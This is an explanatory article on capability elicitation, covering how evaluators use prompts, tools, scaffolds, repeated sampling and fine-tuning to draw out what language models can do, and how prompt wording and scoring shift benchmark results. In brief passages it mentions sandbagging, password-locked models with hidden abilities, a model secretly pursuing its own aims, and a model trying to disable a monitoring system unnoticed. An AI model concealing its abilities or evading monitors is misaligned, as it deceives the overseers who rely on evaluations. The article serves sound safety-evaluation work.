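# Capability elicitation: how evaluators find out what a language model can do

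## What is capability elicitation?

Capability elicitation is the work of getting a trained AI model to show the most it can do on a task. A tester may reword the instructions, give the model tools, let it attempt the task many times or train it a little further, and any of these can change the score. A low score can therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester did too little to bring it out. The difference matters most when the ability is dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems, because a company or government that wrongly believes the model lacks it may leave out a safeguard.

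### Models and how developers train them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. It works in tokens, which are short chunks of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. At each step the model computes how likely every possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick is usually partly random, so the same model can answer the same question well on one try and badly on the next. The input text, called the prompt, can be a bare question or a page of instructions with worked examples.

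*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make such a model in stages. Pre-training, the main training stage, comes first and uses the most computing power. Over weeks or months, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. This produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but mostly continues whatever text it receives. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers.

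In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure rewards the good ones and penalises the bad ones, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded kind more common. The scores can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Developers have used this method to train models that write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Bengio and colleagues call such models reasoning systems.

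### Tests, agents and scaffolds

Evaluators usually measure a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method. Some benchmarks are lists of exam questions, while others contain tasks that take many steps, such as repairing a faulty program. For these longer tasks, evaluators have to turn the model into an agent, a system that uses tools and acts step by step towards a goal with little human help.

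A language model only outputs text, so an agent also needs a second program, called the scaffold. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task and of the tools it may use. The model replies with, say, a command to open a file. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on tokens or time. On long tasks the scaffold also has to manage memory, because a model can take in only so much text at once. Scaffolds range from a few dozen lines of code to elaborate commercial products, and two teams testing the same model may be using quite different ones.

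For agents, a percentage of tasks solved is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the tasks were. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, reports a time horizon instead. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled professionals to do the tasks and timing them. METR then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore has, by METR's estimate, an even chance at a task that takes an expert two hours. The expert's time is a measure of the task's difficulty, and the agent may finish in minutes. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning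 and cybersecurity, so the horizon does not measure how well an agent does office work in general.

Testers who adjust prompts and scaffolds need two separate sets of tasks. They make their adjustments on the development set, then take the final score from the test set, which they don't use until the adjustments are finished. Without this separation, they could end up with a prompt that works only on the questions they used to adjust it, and the score would overstate the model's ability. METR, for example, picks a scaffold and fixes technical problems on a small development set, then runs the agent on a larger test set.

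### What counts as elicitation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, founded in 2023, that tests leading models. Its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* defines these experiments as ones that "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities after training, to establish its capability profile, meaning what it can and cannot do. Others have since adopted this definition. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, keeps the wording almost unchanged. It notes that the US standards agency NIST calls the same activity "performance optimisation", and adds that elicitation does not always aim for the upper limit of a model's abilities. An evaluator who wants to know how well a customer-service assistant will work in ordinary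 use should elicit only to that level. Safety testing usually does aim for the upper limit, and there elicitation means getting the most out of a model.

The methods fall into five families, and one task can illustrate all of them. Suppose a tester gives a model a file of 10,000 sales records and asks which product lost the most money last year.

The easiest method is prompting. The tester rewrites the request more clearly, or tells the model to plan first and split the problem into parts. The next method is to give the model tools. With a Python interpreter, the model can write a short program to add up the records instead of working out the sums in text, which it would probably get wrong. A scaffold lets the model try again after an error. If the program crashes, the scaffold sends the error message back to the model, which can then correct the code. Some scaffolds run several copies of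 a model that criticise one another's answers.

A model's output is partly random, so a tester can get a better answer by running the model repeatedly, say ten times, and selecting the best result. This requires a way to identify the best result, such as a majority vote, an automatic check or a second model that grades the answers. Selection can also happen within a single attempt. In one agent that METR (2024) built, the model proposed eight possible actions at every step, and a second model, trained on human ratings of such actions, chose the one to carry out.

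The last family is further training, which, unlike the others, changes the model's weights. The tester fine-tunes the model on similar tasks, or just on following instructions and using tools properly, and then tests the altered model. Fine-tuning requires more access than the other methods, because an outside evaluator can train a model only if its weights are public or the developer provides a way to train it.

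It is debatable whether all of these techniques count as elicitation. AISI's list covers the first four families but leaves out further training, while METR, in its guidelines for eliciting models, asks for at least basic fine-tuning. The verbs "unlock" and "enhance" also describe different things. A clearer prompt plausibly unlocks something that was already in the model, while a web browser gives it information it never had, and fine-tuning could do either. METR's stated goal is a score that represents the abilities someone could reach with a plausible amount of post-training enhancement, which means any technique that raises a model's performance after its main training. A tester with this goal doesn't need to settle whether the model already had an ability, only whether a person with ordinary skill and resources could get the behaviour out of it.

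### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluation measured and the performance the model would have reached with better elicitation. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 tasks and simply asks for the answers, and the model solves 40. When told to reason step by step, it solves 55. When the tester also gives it tools, it solves 70.

| Set-up (invented figures) | Tasks solved out of 100 | Shortfall against the best set-up tried |
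|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 40 | 30 |
| Told to reason step by step | 55 | 15 |
| Step-by-step reasoning and tools | 70 | 0 |

The model's weights are the same in all three rows. If the tester had stopped after the first, the published score would have been 40 and the gap at least 30 tasks. The gap could be larger because the zero in the last row is relative only to what this tester tried. If another team later built a better scaffold and reached 80, the tester's best result would turn out to have had a gap of 10. Evaluators can establish a minimum gap by trying harder and comparing scores, but they can't observe the maximum. For this reason, METR proposes in its example protocol for evaluations that a safety margin be added to the measured score to allow for what further work might reveal.

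The example also shows why a score is hard to use on its own. "The model solves 40% of these tasks" describes how the model performs with one prompt and no tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is "a claim about a testing configuration" unless it comes with an account of how the testers elicited them.

Comparisons between models suffer from the same problem. Giving every model an identical prompt is fair when the question is how models respond to that prompt. But if the prompt suits one model better than another, the ranking partly reflects that fit. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators always score answers by the same rules, but choose how far to standardise prompts and settings based on the purpose of the test. It also warns of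 the opposite error, in which elicitation overfits to the test tasks and gives a misleading estimate. Its guide lists tuning and reporting on the same data among the most common and consequential mistakes.

### Who elicits, and why

Developers elicit capabilities because they want their models to perform well. A company that sells a coding assistant has a strong incentive to look for the prompt, tools and scaffold that get the most from its model. Most of this work is done as ordinary product engineering and isn't called elicitation. Developers also tend to be better at it than outsiders. METR, which publishes its own agents as a baseline, expects the companies to have significantly better ones.

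Safety evaluators worry instead that a test will miss a dangerous ability and that someone else will find it after release. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) cites numerous cases in which people drew out latent capabilities from a model, sometimes long after its release.

METR gives three reasons for testing what a model could do with some improvement, as well as what it does as delivered. First, someone may modify the model if its developer publishes the weights, a thief steals them or an employee has access to them. Second, even if the weights are secure, a widely used model has many users trying many prompts, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what one of them will find. Third, an outside evaluator may suspect that the developer adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while leaving most of the underlying ability intact, and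 active elicitation makes this harder to do.

How much elicitation is enough depends on which malicious users the evaluator is concerned about. UK AISI notes that they differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can pay for. An evaluator concerned about amateurs can reasonably stop at good prompts and common tools, but one concerned about a hostile state has to assume capable engineers and a large budget, and will rarely be able to match either. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of its own testing, acknowledges that the results may generally underestimate the upper limit of what models can do.

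### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Evaluators use elicitation when they test a model's abilities, such as whether it can write a convincing fraudulent email. Other tests measure a model's tendencies, or propensities, which are how it usually behaves when it could behave in several ways. These tests might check whether it flatters its users or takes needless risks with their money.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system can produce the best allocation, but it has a bias about age or gender, so its allocations are unfair or inefficient whenever those factors are present. A tester who saw only the poor results might conclude that the system was bad at scheduling.

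They also express the contrast mathematically. For abilities they use a standard model from the theory of educational and psychological testing, in which the probability of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the ability of the person or system taking the test, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the odds change around that difficulty. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and from there more ability only ever helps. Tendencies are different because one can have too much of them as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

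P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. Their final version also makes the curve steeper when the range is narrow. One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system takes the 1% chance of $500 and an overcautious one takes the certain $10, so both miss the best option, the 50% chance of $30, even if they do the arithmetic correctly.

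A tester measuring ability changes the prompt and tools until the model does its best. These changes can ruin a test of tendency, which is meant to measure what the model does without them. For example, if a model declines a task on ethical grounds, METR tells evaluators of ability to treat the refusal as a fault to fix, reasoning that a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove it. Someone studying tendencies would instead record the refusal as a finding.

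Risk assessments consider both what a model can do and what it tends to do. When the danger is that a person will misuse a model, the person supplies the intention, so the model's ability matters more than its tendencies, at least if the person can get past its refusals. When the danger is that a model will act harmfully on its own, it needs both the ability and the tendency to do so. A model's tendencies can also distort a test of its ability, since it might sandbag, or conceal its true ability during an evaluation.

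## What does it mean for a model to have an ability it does not show?

A model can fail a test of an ability and still have the ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the ability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively supply the ability. An ability the model possesses is hidden from anyone who doesn't know such a prompt.

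Their example is translating single French words into English. Telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, and if the answers improve, the model already had the vocabulary. Putting a French–English dictionary in the prompt is unreasonable, because a model that knew no French could look the words up. Some prompts fall in between, such as one with twenty translated words as examples, and the definition gives no rule for how much help is too much.

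A model can show an ability to some users and not to others. Greenblatt and colleagues mention an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A user who always opened that way would underestimate what such a model can do.

### Philosophical accounts of ability

Philosophers had already worked on the same problem for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) separates general from specific ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court, without a racquet, has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability to serve right now. The best-known theory, the conditional analysis, holds that a person can do something when they would do it if they tried. In one well-known counterexample, a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, yet presumably had the ability to make it. In another, someone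 with a pathological horror of red sweets might take one if they chose to, but be unable to make that choice.

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to language models. In their account, a model has an ability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". They define the model as its weights and architecture, so the prompt, the method of picking tokens and most of the surrounding software count as background conditions.

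Here, a model is "trying" to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. This doesn't require an intention. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change to 58 when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when the tester writes "plus" instead of the plus sign. A model instructed to answer 57 to every question also gets the original sum right, but it still answers 57 when 23 is replaced with 24.

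A similar check shows the problem with the dictionary prompt. If the tester swapped the entries for "dog" and "cat" and the translations changed to match, the model was looking words up, and its success would be little evidence of how well it knows French.

The account also explains how a model can refuse a request it is able to fulfil. Developers use human ratings to train models to refuse harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly reduces how often a model tries, without affecting how well it does when it tries. They concede that a perfectly trained model, which no prompt could get to attempt hate speech, would pose the same problem as the person who can't choose a red sweet. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say the training had removed the ability. They suggest also requiring that some action practically available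 to the model would lead to the result.

### Three hard cases

Harding and Sharadin would usually deny that a model has an ability if it succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts. They imagine a program that picks every token at random. It could produce any correct answer by luck, but it would have almost no abilities. They make an exception for harmful abilities, where a single success may be a concern, so the required reliability depends on what is at stake. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead uses two thresholds for the probability of success. A task is effectively impossible for the model below the first, which is close to zero, and the model has a stable ability above the second. A success rate of one in 10,000 would normally fall between them.

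Still, this rate can be far above chance. A program choosing at random among 100,000 tokens would produce one particular 20-token answer once in 10^100 attempts. The rate can also be enough for someone who is able to check answers automatically. The probability of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n,

which is about 63% for 10,000 attempts and 99% for 46,000. The model alone is unreliable, but the model combined with a checker and a large budget is not. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating very complex scaffolding as part of a new model, and on that view the ability might belong only to the combination.

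Suppose a model succeeds at a task only after tens of millions of tokens. The definition in Greenblatt and colleagues sets no limit on how long the model may work, so the model has the ability if the prompt is reasonable. Harding and Sharadin agree if the success is reliable. Working time is a background condition, like the time an expert gets to examine a vase that may be a forgery. If a product stops the model much earlier, the model has the general ability but lacks what they call a deployment-specific one. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, propose modelling the computing a system uses on a question as a separate quantity, which depends on the question, the system's tendency to use computing, and technical factors such as hardware. An evaluator could then report how much computing the success took, which is more useful than a yes or no.

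Suppose a model succeeds at a task only after training on a thousand solutions. Under the definition in Greenblatt and colleagues, the original model clearly lacks the ability, because the definition covers only what prompts can bring out. They acknowledge that it therefore leaves out abilities that someone with access to the weights could easily obtain. Harding and Sharadin regard the trained model as a different model, since fine-tuning differs only in degree from training a new model that starts from the old weights. But if the fine-tuning takes very little computing compared with the original training, they count the trained model's success as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. Training on a thousand solutions would usually take little enough computing, so success would count as evidence if the model solves new problems and doesn't just repeat the thousand.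 Whether such training reveals an ability or teaches it is partly an empirical question.

An evaluator could also look inside the model to try to determine whether it has an ability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a view on which a model can add if any circuit in its network can perform addition, even if that circuit is never active. On this view, an evaluator could look for the circuit before any extra training. This is easier to imagine for addition than for a broad ability such as breaking into computer systems.

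### Best performance or average performance

So far, an ability has meant what a model does under the best reasonable conditions. Jo and Wilson set out theories of ability from educational testing that work with averages instead. In the simplest, adapted for language models, the score on question i is

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ,

where θᵢ is the model's underlying ability on the question, s(xᵢ) is the effect of the particular wording and εᵢ is random error. They assume that the effect of wording averages zero over all the natural ways of asking the question. The ability is then the expected score over those wordings.

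Suppose a model scores 30% with each of nine wordings of a test and 90% with a tenth. If all ten are equally natural, the averaging definition puts its ability at 36%, while Greenblatt and colleagues would look at the 90%. The average better predicts the results of an ordinary user, who asks in whatever words come to mind, but a malicious user can search for the tenth wording and keep using it. Jo and Wilson don't claim that any one theory is correct.

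### Why a score is a lower bound

If ability means best performance, success and failure are unequal as evidence. The argument has four premises:

1. A model possesses an ability if at least one reasonable set-up brings it out.
2. A tester who sees the model genuinely succeed has found such a set-up.
3. A tester can try only some of the possible set-ups.
4. Failure in all of those is compatible with success in one that the tester didn't try.

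The first two premises imply that a success shows the ability exists. The last two imply that a failure shows only that the methods tried did not find it. The same holds for scores. If T is the collection of set-ups tried and E the collection of all reasonable ones, then

best score in T ≤ best score in E,

because everything in T is also in E. The measured score is a lower bound, and the elicitation gap is the distance between the two sides. Greenblatt and colleagues make this point about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. People regularly discover new ones, so the known ones give only a lower bound on what is possible.

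The second premise is the weakest, because a success may be a fluke. Someone who rolls a six was able to roll a six in one sense, but had no control over it. Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, argues for this reason that success doesn't always entail ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise holds that passing a single test doesn't establish a capacity.

With language models, memorisation is a more common problem than luck. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so its correct answers were weak evidence of causal reasoning. They also describe how BERT, an older language model, did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. It did so largely by using simple shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse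 on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. "One success" in the argument therefore has to mean one set-up in which the model succeeds reliably on problems it hasn't seen. Even then, the lower bound holds only within the statistical error of the score.

Failures can also mislead for mundane reasons. One of the survey's examples is a false-belief test, which checks whether a model understands that other people can believe something false. A base model may be unable to answer in the required format but still show that understanding in the probabilities it assigns to the possible completions.

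The fourth premise is true, but a failed search is still evidence that the ability is absent. Suppose a tester thinks a model is as likely to have an ability as to lack it, and uses methods that find such abilities nine times in ten when they are present. After a failed search, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50% to about 9%. If the methods work only half the time, it falls only to 33%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often the methods find an ability that is present. Evaluators can measure that rate only on models they know have the ability, so Greenblatt and colleagues built models with deliberately hidden abilities.

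### Do safety decisions need an upper bound?

Some critics think evaluators worry too much about upper bounds on what a model can do. Showing that a model did something dangerous in one set-up is much easier than showing that it would not do so in any set-up. Governments may also need only a demonstration, since seeing a model copy itself across the internet or design a weapon would give them a reason to act. If a model were dangerous, skilled testers would probably be able to produce such a demonstration.

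The critics add that few safety standards in other fields rest on claims that something can never happen. Aircraft are safe because engineers know the conditions they must fly in, design for those conditions and keep the aircraft within them. A developer could similarly restrict where a model operates and collect evidence that it is safe there.

Defenders of upper bounds reply that people will treat a lack of demonstrations as evidence of safety whether or not they should, and will be most tempted to do so when a company can release a model only if it passes the tests. They also point out that aviation uses upper bounds of a kind, such as a limit on how often a wing material fails within a given range of temperatures. But, as the critics accept, the conditions in which people use a language model vary in far more ways than an aircraft's operating conditions, which can be described by a few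 measurements such as temperature, pressure and speed.

The critics are right about decisions to restrict a model, since one convincing demonstration of an ability can be enough to justify them. On their view, a decision to release a model is harder to defend, because it relies on testers' failure to produce such a demonstration. Restricting the conditions under which the model operates narrows what testers need to rule out, but the developer can't enforce those restrictions once the weights are public.

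### Who could bring the ability out

"Could this model do it?" has different answers depending on who would be using the ability. One distinction separates current, future and self-elicitation.

Current elicitation concerns what people could get the model to do with today's tools and the access they have. For a model behind a company's interface, that means prompts, scaffolds and whatever fine-tuning the company permits. Evaluators can test this directly, though not exhaustively.

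Future elicitation applies to a model that becomes widely available, for instance because its developer publishes the weights. People may then work on it for years with methods that don't exist yet. Evaluators can't use those methods in a test today, so they have to forecast how much the methods will improve the model's performance.

Self-elicitation concerns whether a model that was secretly pursuing its own aims could do something dangerous when it served those aims. An ability hidden from every tester might still be available to the model, because the model wouldn't need anyone to find the right prompt.

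In hard cases, whether a model counts as having an ability can depend on whether a person or the model itself would use it. If an ability appears only after training on a thousand solutions, anyone with the weights and the solutions can get it, but a deployed model usually cannot train itself. Success once in 10,000 attempts can be enough for a person who can retry in private, but it is much less useful to a model whose failures people would notice.

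### Best performance and consistency

Retries make such a difference because a model's best performance can be far above what it does every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each containing four versions of a task that differ in details such as names, wording or layout. Each of 18 models attempted every prompt six times, without tools.

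The usual measure of best performance is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For consistency, Kelly and colleagues use pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If a model answers correctly c times out of n, then

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that gets a prompt right five times out of six has a pass@4 of 100%, because any four of its attempts include a success. Its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Applied to a whole family, the strict measure requires sixteen correct answers, four on each of the four prompts. A model that was right five times out of six on every prompt would manage that about 1% of the time.

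| Model | Single attempt correct | At least one of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The three models are almost indistinguishable when compared by their best performance. Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, the cause is rarely a missing ability. If an ability were missing, a model that failed one prompt in a family should tend to fail the others, but they found only a weak tendency to do so. Among the twelve best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had only one failed prompt.

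That conclusion depends on how broadly one describes the ability. On average, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while models had little trouble with the other three. Those 15 models can evidently solve that type of puzzle, but it is less clear that they can solve that version, and trying again would rarely have helped.

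Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so models fail more often on the test than they would in everyday use. They also counted refusals as failures. Counting refusals and other non-answers as correct would have raised Claude Opus 5.5's score on the strict measure from 63.0% to 67.4%, so part of its shortfall reflects a tendency to refuse.

Elicitation can make a model more consistent even when its best performance cannot improve. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its strict score increased from 63.1% to 80.5%, while its score for succeeding at least once stayed at 100%.

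Which figure matters for safety depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone looking for a software flaw on their own computer can discard fifteen failures and use the one success. A model trying to switch off a monitoring system unnoticed might get only one attempt, and if it succeeded just one time in sixteen, its operators would probably catch it.

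## How much does the prompt change the score?

Evaluators usually start with the prompt, because they can change it with only an ordinary user's access. The effect on scores varies widely. In some experiments, changing the prompt's layout moved a model's accuracy by more than 70 points, while in others, three very different prompts gave almost identical scores.

### What testers change

The smallest changes to a prompt are to its format, such as punctuation, spacing, capital letters, or whether the answer options are labeled with letters or numbers. These changes don't alter what the question means.

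Testers can also put worked examples before the question. A "five-shot" prompt contains five solved questions, which show the model what kind of answer to give and sometimes how to reach it.

Evaluators can also prompt the model to reason step by step, so that it can use each intermediate result it writes down in every later step. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) recounts how this technique developed. In 2022, Wei and colleagues improved results in arithmetic and common-sense reasoning with examples that spelled out the reasoning. Kojima and colleagues then got a similar effect without examples by adding a short phrase that prompted the model to reason.

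Wang and colleagues added a majority vote over several chains of reasoning, a method called self-consistency. If a model is right 60% of the time on a question with two options, the majority of five independent answers is right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers that to 32%, so voting helps only when the right answer is already the model's most likely one.

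In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) combined examples, reasoning and voting in a method called Medprompt, which they tested on OpenAI's GPT-4. For each medical exam question, Medprompt finds the five most similar questions in a training set and puts them in the prompt, with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them earlier. It then asks the question five times, shuffling the answer options each time because models tend to favour certain positions, and takes the most common answer.

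On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five fixed examples and 90.2% with Medprompt. Within Medprompt, step-by-step reasoning added 3.4 points, and the examples and the voting added 2.2 each. These gains are approximate because they depend on the order in which Nori and colleagues added the techniques. GPT-4 also scored higher when the reasoning in its examples was its own (86.9%) than when clinicians had written it for an earlier system (83.8%), so subject experts don't necessarily write the best prompts.

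### Formatting alone

Those techniques give the model something to work with. It is more surprising that layout can matter as much. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a set of rules that generates plausible layouts for a prompt while keeping its wording and examples fixed. For each model and task they measured

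spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

over the layouts tried. With ten random layouts for each of 53 classification tasks, the median spread was 7.5 points. The spread reached 76 points in LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta.

One task was to decide whether a stereotype in a short passage concerned gender, profession, race or religion. Accuracy was 83% without colons after the labels "passage" and "answer" in the prompt, but 4% with them, well below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing.

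Scores still depended on the prompt's layout when models were larger, were given more examples or had been trained on instructions. Sclar and colleagues searched 320 layouts per task and found a median spread of 6.4 points for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with a maximum of 56. For the largest LLaMA 2 model, the median was 17 and the maximum 88.

No layout suited every model, either. If one of the two larger LLaMA 2 models led the other by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that it trailed by at least two points in another. A tester also could not expect to improve a layout bit by bit. Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, as one would expect if the scores for the three layouts came in random order.

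Newer open models had the same weakness. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied only the character that separates the examples in a prompt, such as a comma, a line break or a hash sign. On MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, this changed the scores of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by as much as 23% in either direction. The choice of separator could put any of the compared models in first place. Naming the separator in the prompt made the models more robust to this choice.

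### How much of the effect came from scoring?

Part of the sensitivity came from how testers marked the answers. One common automatic method searches the output for an exact form, such as a single letter, and gives no credit for a correct answer in any other form. Another compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, without having it write an answer.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, replaced both older scoring methods with a judge, a second language model that sees the question, the correct answer and the response, and decides whether the response matches the correct answer. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompts each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the older scoring, depending on the prompt. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared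 with half a point under the judge. The average correlation between the rankings of the four open models under different prompts also rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

Rankings can be stable without a judge. When Hua and colleagues checked answers to a set of mathematics problems with software that recognises when two expressions are equal, the rankings had a correlation of 0.96.

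Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their evidence is strong on easy questions and weaker on hard ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the judge raised the correlation among the same four models only from 0.15 to 0.50. They also had people mark a sample of Gemma-2's answers. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions got the same mark under all twelve prompts, but on GPQA Diamond only 52% did.

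Changing the prompt for a whole test may barely change the average score, even when results on individual questions change a lot, because each prompt brings out some answers that the others miss. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured this variation in four open models. On average, 54% of the variability on individual questions came from the interaction between wording and question, meaning that the best wording differed from one question to the next. A single wording was rarely the best or the worst throughout.

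A judge's verdicts can also depend on its prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had judges choose the better of two responses to each of ten questions, using two prompts with the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both prompts on eight of the ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. This is a very small sample, and the task is harder than the one Hua and colleagues gave their judge, which was to check a response against a known answer. When they swapped Google's judge for one from OpenAI, the scores on ARC-Challenge hardly changed. Still, *JudgeSense* (2026) reasonably argues that evaluators who use a judge for scoring should measure how much its verdicts depend on its prompt.

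A low score caused by the prompt needs a different fix from one caused by the scoring. A tester who saw Gemma-2 score 25% might have spent days rewriting the prompt when it would have been better to change how the answers were marked.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models work step by step by default, so they already use one of the main prompting techniques. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested how much prompts still matter for eight such models, using 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. The first prompt simply asked for the answer, the second told the model it was an expert instructor and prescribed a method for eliminating wrong options, and the third required the model to reply with only a single letter.

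| Model | Plain question | Expert role and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |

Asking for a single letter would have stopped an older model from reasoning, but these models reason before they begin the visible answer. Voting over five answers added less than two points for the strongest models, because they usually gave the same wrong answer all five times. Switching off built-in reasoning mattered more, lowering GPT-5's score by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4's by 2.5 on these questions. On a separate test of 77 questions released after the models' training data ended, their scores fell by 5.2 and 7.8 points.

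The top models had almost no room to improve, so Ku's experiment can't show that better prompts don't help them, only that plain or restrictive prompts didn't lower their scores. The small DeepSeek model had plenty of room to improve, and its average score also barely changed, although Ku could not statistically rule out differences of two points.

Techniques that helped older models can lower the scores of newer ones. Microsoft researchers returned to medical questions in *From Medprompt to o1* and found that, even without special prompting, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, largely outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt, and that adding worked examples to the prompt made o1-preview's answers worse.

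Reasoning models can still fail because of an odd prompt. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find harmless-looking text that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The search inserted trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins around the instructions, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. The main problem was the answer format rather than the mathematics, because in most responses the model copied out the placeholder for the final answer instead of replacing it.

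Models' answers also seem to depend on the prompt's wording when there is no clear right answer. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to pick and rank the top twenty from a list of borderline genes, using two prompts with similar meanings. For some models, the two selections had very little overlap. Repeating either prompt gave nearly the same list each time, so running one prompt many times would not have revealed this sensitivity.

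Together, these results suggest that prompt wording matters much less than it did in 2023 for capable models on well-graded questions with definite answers. They are weaker evidence about long tasks, where the prompt may need to explain a strategy as well as ask a question.

### The MMLU contest of December 2023

MMLU scores showed how much prompting could affect a public comparison between the best models of the day. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023. Its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gave the model's MMLU score as 90.04%, the first above the 89.8% estimated for human experts. The report listed the previous best result as GPT-4's 86.4%.

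The two scores came from different methods. GPT-4 received five worked examples, while Google asked Gemini Ultra to reason through each question 32 times. If enough of the 32 answers agreed, Google took the majority answer. Otherwise, it used the single answer the model gave without step-by-step reasoning. Google set the required level of agreement for each model using a separate validation set.

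The report's tables also compare the models under the same methods. With five examples, GPT-4 led Gemini Ultra by 2.7 points. With a plain vote over 32 chains of reasoning, it still led, by 87.3% to 85.0%. Gemini Ultra took the lead only when Google added the fallback to the direct answer. The fallback raised Gemini Ultra's score by another five points and barely changed GPT-4's.

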